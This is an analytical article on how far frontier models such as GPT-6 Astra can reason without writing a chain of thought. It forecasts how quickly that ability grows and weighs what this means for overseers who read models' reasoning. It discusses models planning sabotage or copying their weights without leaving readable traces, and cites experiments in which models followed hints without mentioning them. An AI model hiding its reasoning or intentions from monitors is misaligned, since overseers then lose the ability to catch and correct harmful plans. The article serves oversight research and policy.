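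Astra was only modestly ahead of its competitors overall, but its math horizon without written reasoning was more than six times as long as that of any model AISI had tested earlier. The comparison is loose because index points can't be converted into doublings. Still, it shows that general capability is a poor guide to how much a model can do without written reasoning. Two models can reach similar scores while one relies much more on its chain of thought.

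### Reasoning traces in the training data

Earlier models' written reasoning could be part of why pretraining improved. The web contains more and more text by reasoning models, and OpenAI can use its own models' full chains of thought, which it hides from users. It is not public whether OpenAI pretrained Astra on any of these chains of thought.

If traces were the main cause, the gains should be largest in subjects where models have written a lot of them, such as math and programming. Astra's score on Codeforces programming contest problems rose from 54% to 79%, and its competition math score nearly doubled. But it also gained a lot on grid puzzles and on keeping track of what characters believe. Traces on those subjects exist too, and a model could transfer what it learned from one subject to another, so these results don't settle whether traces were the main cause.

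The perplexity results can't settle this either. Training on millions of worked solutions will lower a model's perplexity on math text whether or not the model also learns to skip the steps. Settling the question would take a second pretraining run with the traces replaced by other text of similar quality. Without that replacement, the comparison would partly measure the amount of good math in the data.

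The training experiments give some reason for doubt, because fine-tuning on full traces mostly taught models to write more. Web text that skips steps to varying degrees might have a different effect, but nobody has shown this at Astra's scale.

### Reinforcement learning and shorter answers

RL could have taught Astra to skip written reasoning it doesn't need, to answer better when it can't write any, or both. Only better answers without written reasoning would lengthen its horizon.

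OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra tends to produce shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. The company concludes that Astra seems to have both less tendency and less need to write out its reasoning. AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style, which people can generally follow, although more of its phrases are unclear. According to Инк, the causes OpenAI identified for harder-to-read reasoning include training methods and the wish to save computation. Rewarding a model for short answers would have this kind of effect, but OpenAI hasn't said that it did so with Astra.

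A model trained to write briefly would get some practice at doing more per token, which could carry over to tests where it can't write out its reasoning. But in the experiments on RL with thinking switched off, models improved largely by writing longer answers, which they can't do in a test that allows only a number.

RL works best on problems whose answers a program can check. If OpenAI had used RL to train immediate answers directly, Astra's immediate answers to such problems should have improved most. Sudoku and KenKen are about as easy to check as any puzzle, and Astra still gets most of them wrong. This is weak evidence against such training, because OpenAI may never have trained on these puzzles.

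RL may also have affected how much of its ability each model shows when it answers immediately. If GPT-5.6 Sol was too used to reasoning at length to do its best at immediate answers, it may have been able to do more in one pass than its 3.6-minute result suggests. If Astra had a lot of practice with short or empty chains of thought, its result would reflect more of its ability, and part of the jump would come from how people test models. If the same brief practice at immediate answers improved Sol much more than Astra, that would account for part of the gap.

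### Recurrent depth

In the week of the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looped layers. The report alarmed AI safety researchers, who worried that the model would do more of its reasoning where nobody could read it (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers criticized the story and said they had limited the use of this architecture.

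Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before it.

If that is right, Astra's depth is not unusual for its time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years earlier. Redwood Research projected that the depth of ordinary models would grow by about 22% a year, which would also have doubled it over that period. Looping may have been an efficient way to reach a depth that OpenAI would otherwise have reached by adding layers.

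More depth should help most with long chains of dependent steps. The results on chains of facts roughly fit this, since Astra managed about twice as many hops as Sol. But OpenAI hasn't said how the two models differ in depth.

Another informal test compared several OpenAI models on longer chains. It gave each model a list of small updates to four numbers, such as subtracting one from another, and asked for the final value of one of the numbers. Astra could handle lists roughly four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to 50%.

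The test's author then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple list of operations without working through every step, because repeated division, for example, makes some final values much more likely than others. Two new versions of the test used only operations that can produce any value, such as swapping two of the numbers. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled lists about three times as long as any other model could.

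If depth alone set the limit, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 shouldn't be able to handle seven times as many steps of the same kind. GPT-4 may have used only a small part of its depth. That would fit the controlled experiments, in which better training greatly extended what networks of a fixed size could do. Astra may also combine some of the steps, so a modest increase in depth could let it handle many more of them. The swaps can be combined for the same reason that the cup shuffles can.

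A third possibility is that Astra's depth can grow over a whole text even if it is limited for each token. In the simplest looped design, each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. But developers can save memory by letting different loops share storage, and the first loop for a new token can then read what a later loop stored for the previous token. Results from late in the network would return to its beginning with every token, even a filler token, so the depth would increase with the length of the text. A research model with recurrent depth has used such a scheme.

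OpenAI hasn't published how Astra stores these results. If Astra did work this way, Pachocki's statement would be seriously misleading, because most readers would take it to mean that little had changed since GPT-4. The list test can't show whether Astra works this way. Its updates come in the order a model has to carry them out, which would suit such a design, but better training could equally explain a lead of three or four times.

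Studies of open models provide little evidence that looping by itself makes a model write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tested two Ouro models on eight tasks with different numbers of loops. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same number of tokens regardless of the number of loops. Between four loops and eight, changes in the length of the chain of thought also did not correlate significantly with changes in how informative it was. These tests changed the number of loops after training, so a model trained with more loops from the start might learn to write less.

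Raschka similarly argues that Astra's reuse of layers doesn't by itself suppress the written chain of thought. More loops might let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so would making the model larger. Raschka's example is the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. You therefore can't tell from the outputs alone whether Astra writes less because it loops or because it is bigger and better trained.

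Recurrent depth may have contributed, and OpenAI's study found that architecture matters. But if Pachocki's figure is right, depth can hardly be the main reason for an eightfold increase in one generation. The main cause is more likely to be better pretraining, with some help from the architecture and perhaps from practice at brief answers. It is not known how much of the pretraining effect comes from reasoning traces.

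### The models after Astra

Astra could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump, and later models should show which. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) brings together the institute's findings from tests of unreleased frontier models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), tracks the risks that AISI set out in May in *Loss of Oversight*. It concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

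Horizons without written reasoning for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 do not appear to be public yet. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but a model can become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to what it can solve in one pass. Outside researchers can't always run the tests. When the researcher who created the list test tried it on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's systems blocked the requests as a possible attempt to copy the model.

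Results for those models would help separate the explanations. If Claude and Gemini made a similar jump without recurrent depth, the cause would more likely be something all the developers share, such as better pretraining or a growing supply of reasoning traces. If Astra stayed far ahead of equally capable models from other companies, its architecture or OpenAI's training methods would become more plausible explanations. Comparing Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra would also be useful if OpenAI disclosed whether the two share pretraining.

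## How fast the set of tasks needing written reasoning could shrink

Until results for later models come out, a forecast has to assume either that the old trend continues from Astra's level or that the pace has changed. The arithmetic is the same either way. If the leading no-CoT horizon is h and horizons double every d days, they reach a longer time L after

d × log₂(L / h) days.

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 with a horizon of about three minutes. An hour is 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings. At 373 days per doubling, horizons would reach an hour after about 1,610 days, around September 2030.

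| Starting point | Doubling time | One hour | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 3 minutes | 373 days | September 2030 | October 2033 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 30.9 minutes | 373 days | August 2027 | September 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 30.9 minutes | 196 days (faster case) | March 2027 | October 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 30.9 minutes | 691 days (slower case) | June 2028 | February 2034 |

At the old pace, Astra's jump brings both dates forward by about three years. But AISI's 30.9 minutes covers only competition math. The second row's dates would be about a year later starting from 15 minutes, the low end of Ward and colleagues' range, and four or five months earlier starting from the 40 minutes that 凤凰网科技 reports.

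Models would take much longer to manage some tasks without written reasoning. Astra's horizon on KenKen puzzles is about 15 seconds. If that also doubled every 373 days, models would not solve half of the puzzles that take people an hour until around September 2034.

The faster case assumes that AI is speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. If unwritten reasoning sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would fall from 373 days to 196. But those scores measure general capability at one company, and unwritten reasoning can improve at a very different rate, as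 Astra shows. Large jumps in the no-CoT horizons of the next Claude and Gemini models would be better evidence for the faster case.

The slower case uses the upper end of Ward and colleagues' confidence interval for the doubling time. This slower pace would make sense if Astra's jump came mostly from OpenAI catching up on pretraining, because that gain would not repeat.

### A forecast for 2030 that came true in three months

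In June 2026, Ward and colleagues extended their trend and projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Measured in o3-mini's reasoning tokens, the horizon would grow from 1,500 to about 3,700 by 2028 and 12,000 by 2030. Even the slow end of their interval gave almost 10 minutes by 2030.

Three months later, Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Their median line reaches 15 minutes in early 2029 and 40 minutes in autumn 2030, so Astra was two and a half to four years early.

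Even at the fast end of their interval, a doubling every 167 days, GPT-5.5's three minutes would have grown to only about five by September. The interval covers uncertainty about the slope of the trend line but leaves out how far above the line a single model might land. The dates in the table have the same weakness. Another jump as large as the one AISI measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would take the math horizon from half an hour to more than four hours in one step.

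### The gap between working with and without writing

Models have also become able to do much longer tasks when they can write. If horizons with written reasoning double every a days and horizons without it double every b days, the ratio between them doubles every

ab / (b − a) days.

With Ward and colleagues' doubling times of 182 and 373 days, the gap doubles every 355 days, or about once a year.

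More recent figures imply that the gap is growing faster. METR (2026) re-estimated its software horizons in January with more tasks, and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October, gives 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. If software horizons double every 129 days, the ratio doubles every 197 days.

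METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

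The longest horizons measured with written reasoning are very uncertain. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and slower growth. If so, the gap between horizons with and without written reasoning is also growing more slowly than METR's figures suggest. But the horizons without written reasoning also come from tidy benchmark questions, and may shrink just as much on real work.

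With those reservations, these are rough estimates of the gap at four points:

| Models | With written reasoning | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | about 0.3 minutes, from the trend | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 3.5 minutes | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 (early 2026) | 12 hours | 3 minutes | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 37 hours, from the trend | 30.9 minutes | about 72 |

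METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for that estimate. The 37-hour figure is based on the assumption that horizons with writing kept doubling every 129 days after Opus 4.6. The table's columns also cover different kinds of tasks, with software tasks in one and math or mixed questions in the other.

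Astra probably narrowed the gap between the horizons with and without written reasoning. To keep the ratio at 240, Astra would need a horizon with written reasoning of about 124 hours, or three working weeks, which is more than three times what the trend predicts. METR's older tasks couldn't have shown whether its horizon was that long. If both earlier trends now resume, the ratio will return to 240 in about a year. If the horizon with written reasoning instead doubles at the slower rate of every 182 days, the return will take about two years.

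### A growing share, depending on how you count

It seems that a growing share of what models can do will need written reasoning, though that depends on which tasks people give them.

If models have time horizons of 12 hours with writing and 3 minutes without, and these double every 182 and 373 days respectively, they will reach about 194 hours and 12 minutes after two years. Models would then no longer need to write for most tasks that take people between 3 and 12 minutes, so fewer of today's tasks would need writing. But tasks that take people between 12 and 194 hours would have come within reach, and those would need writing too.

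If tasks are spread evenly across lengths, with as many between 10 and 11 hours long as between one and two, the share that models can do without written reasoning falls from 0.4% to 0.1%. If tasks are instead spread evenly across doublings of length, starting from one minute, with as many between one and two minutes long as between one and two hours, the share rises from 17% to 26%.

Real workloads contain far more short tasks than long ones, so the second assumption is probably closer to the truth. If so, the share of tasks that need written reasoning will fall. But if tasks are weighted by how many hours they take a human, the share that needs it will still grow, because long tasks account for nearly all the hours.

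### The hardest work and acts of fixed difficulty

The gap between the hardest work a model can do with writing and the hardest it can do without matters to anyone who wants to follow how it proved a theorem or designed a large program. As long as the gap is large, some of the reasoning behind the model's hardest work has to appear in text. This remains true as unwritten reasoning improves, if the hardest work the model can do gets harder at least as quickly.

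Someone who wants to catch a model planning something harmful should care about the absolute horizon. If a harmful act would take a person 20 minutes to plan, GPT-5.5 would probably have had to write some of that planning down. Astra may not have to, and its ability to do a week's work with written reasoning doesn't make unwritten planning easier to catch. On the old trend, horizons would have reached 20 minutes in early 2029.

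Korbak and colleagues' main argument for reading chains of thought is that models need to write them for some tasks. They expect the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of a company's computers, to require long planning. An ordinary transformer has to do such planning partly in text, which they expect people to be able to understand by default.

The same paper acknowledges that the most serious harms may not require difficult reasoning. A model that people routinely trust with important decisions could do a lot of harm with one bad decision that takes little thought. The paper also notes that when monitors have caught misbehavior, it is unclear how often the model needed to write down its intentions and how often it just tended to.

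In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models reveal their reasoning when they need to write it down to complete a task. In earlier experiments, models had been influenced by a hint without mentioning it in their chains of thought. Emmons and colleagues made the bad behavior in those experiments harder, until the models could no longer manage it without writing. The models then wrote out the reasoning that the monitor was looking for. But the researchers set the difficulty for the models of the time, and a later model might do the harder version without writing.

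Developers can make a harmful act more difficult to some extent. With better security and narrower permissions, a model has to plan more to do the same damage. Developers would have to double the amount of planning required about once a year to keep up with the old trend, and would have had to double it about three times between one model and the next to keep up with Astra.

### Who expects visible reasoning to last

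Before Astra, Ward and colleagues wrote that three minutes of unwritten reasoning was probably not enough for complex, long-term plans. They thought that 25 minutes would allow much more, and that reading chains of thought might become substantially less effective within a few years. They later estimated that Astra is already around the 25-minute level.

One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* pointed out that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider a harmful course of action, and that a model on a long task can do this repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is still too little for ambitious long-term planning, provided that AI companies are moderately competent and the measurements reflect the model's real abilities. The second commenter doubted both conditions and found the trend more worrying than the current level.

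The point about repetition is weaker for planning than for simple decisions. Ten half-hour thoughts add up to a five-hour plan only if each can build on the last, which in an ordinary transformer requires text. With simple decisions, a model that takes thousands of actions could make a bad choice at any of them.

People who expect long tasks to keep needing written reasoning rely on the same limit, as does *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. METR's description of long tasks gives another reason to expect this. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of what came before. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up. No model can do all of a task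 like debugging in one pass, however deep its network, because some of the information doesn't exist yet when it starts.

Long tasks will keep producing text, but the text need not be reasoning. A model can run a command, read the result and run the next one, using the commands and files as its memory. If it can do work that would take a person half an hour between commands without writing, overseers may see what it did at each step but not why. Long tasks therefore require written reasoning only where a single step is too hard to do without it.

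### What 25 experts told the UK institute

For their May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. Drawing on the interviews, the literature and their own analysis, they concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. They identified more than twenty ways these properties could erode, and judged that newer methods, such as examining a model's activations, were not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

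The experts disagreed on whether latent reasoning architectures will become dominant. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* defines these as designs in which a model reasons entirely inside its internal state. They also disagreed on whether monitoring a model's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. Someone who thinks it would be has less reason to worry about a rising no-CoT horizon.

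Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest and forthcoming could become a central part of oversight as models come to need written reasoning less. So at least some of them were already planning for that change four months before Astra. Taylor, the lead author, personally considers current oversight "Not great, not terrible," and thinks people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave.

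In the report's ratings, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research, whenever that happens. The ratings are therefore short-term forecasts for a reader who expects that automation within a few years, but not for one who expects it in the 2040s. AISI's December follow-up found some properties weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, which at least suggests that the May report didn't exaggerate the pace.

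### Limiting depth, and what it would cost

Architecture is the factor developers control most. The Frontier Model Forum advises them, other things being equal, to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until other methods give people as much insight as the chain of thought does. Redwood Research offers opaque serial depth as a way to make this preference precise.

Redwood gives 17,000 as the maximum for open models and would be surprised if any closed model that reasons in text had more than twice that. If developers agreed on a limit of 35,000, ordinary transformers and many looped ones would fall within it. A network as small as Gemma 3 1B that took a thousand latent steps in a row would exceed it by a factor of more than 50.

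Such a limit would rule out the most abrupt change, but it might not have stopped Astra, whose depth is fairly ordinary if Pachocki is right. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with extra depth having contributed significantly. In either case, developers could keep improving pretraining under such a limit.

A limit on depth would also need rules about how models work together. When models pass on memories or messages as activations, Redwood counts the whole chain toward the total depth, because no text interrupts it. It also asks companies to disclose when they distill from very deep models, since a shallower student might inherit some of the danger. In a companion proposal, Redwood Research (2026) asks companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or communication.

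Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. If a new architecture doesn't produce readable reasoning, developers could reconsider using it, or explain the choice in the documentation when they release the model. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend preserving readable reasoning in every case, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the text less informative but the model much safer, and a firm commitment to readable reasoning would rule that out.

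All of this takes money and time. OpenAI found a trade-off between model size and reasoning effort. Suppose a large model solves a problem with 1,000 tokens and a model half its size needs 4,000. The smaller model uses about half the computation per token, so it needs about twice as much in total. The user also waits longer, because the model generates tokens one after another.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that accepts these disadvantages alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September, Pachocki responded to the reporting on Astra's architecture by writing that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability" (quoted in TNW, 2026). He and Greenblatt took opposite sides in that exchange, but both had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect reading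 chains of thought to become more important as people use AI in higher-stakes settings. That would make the disadvantages easier to justify, but a company that accepts them would still share the safety benefit with everyone else.

Measuring the change is much easier than slowing it. Ward and colleagues recommend that companies track no-CoT horizons, and note that their tests need little computation. Taylor and colleagues also want risk assessments to project such measurements forward, so that safety arguments don't go out of date unnoticed. A company that argued in June 2026 that its models could do only a few minutes of work without written reasoning, and that this limit would double about once a year, would have had to revise the argument by September.
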